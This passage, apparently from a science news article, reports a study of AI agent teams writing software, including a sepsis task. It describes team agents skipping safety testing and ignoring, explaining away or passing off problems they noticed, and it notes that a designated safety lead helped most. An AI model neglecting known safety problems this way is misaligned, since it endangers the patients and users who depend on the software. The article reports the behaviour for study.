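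Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders. Each agent kept to its own part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished software was safe, and when they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, making every agent personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either, much as reminding Kupfer and colleagues' participants of their responsibility didn't make them check more. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part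 of the program.

The comparison treats a single agent's choice as correct, but a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. The safety lead also ran on the same model as the rest of the team. It could therefore take responsibility for a problem the others had ignored, but it might not recognise one the model doesn't understand.
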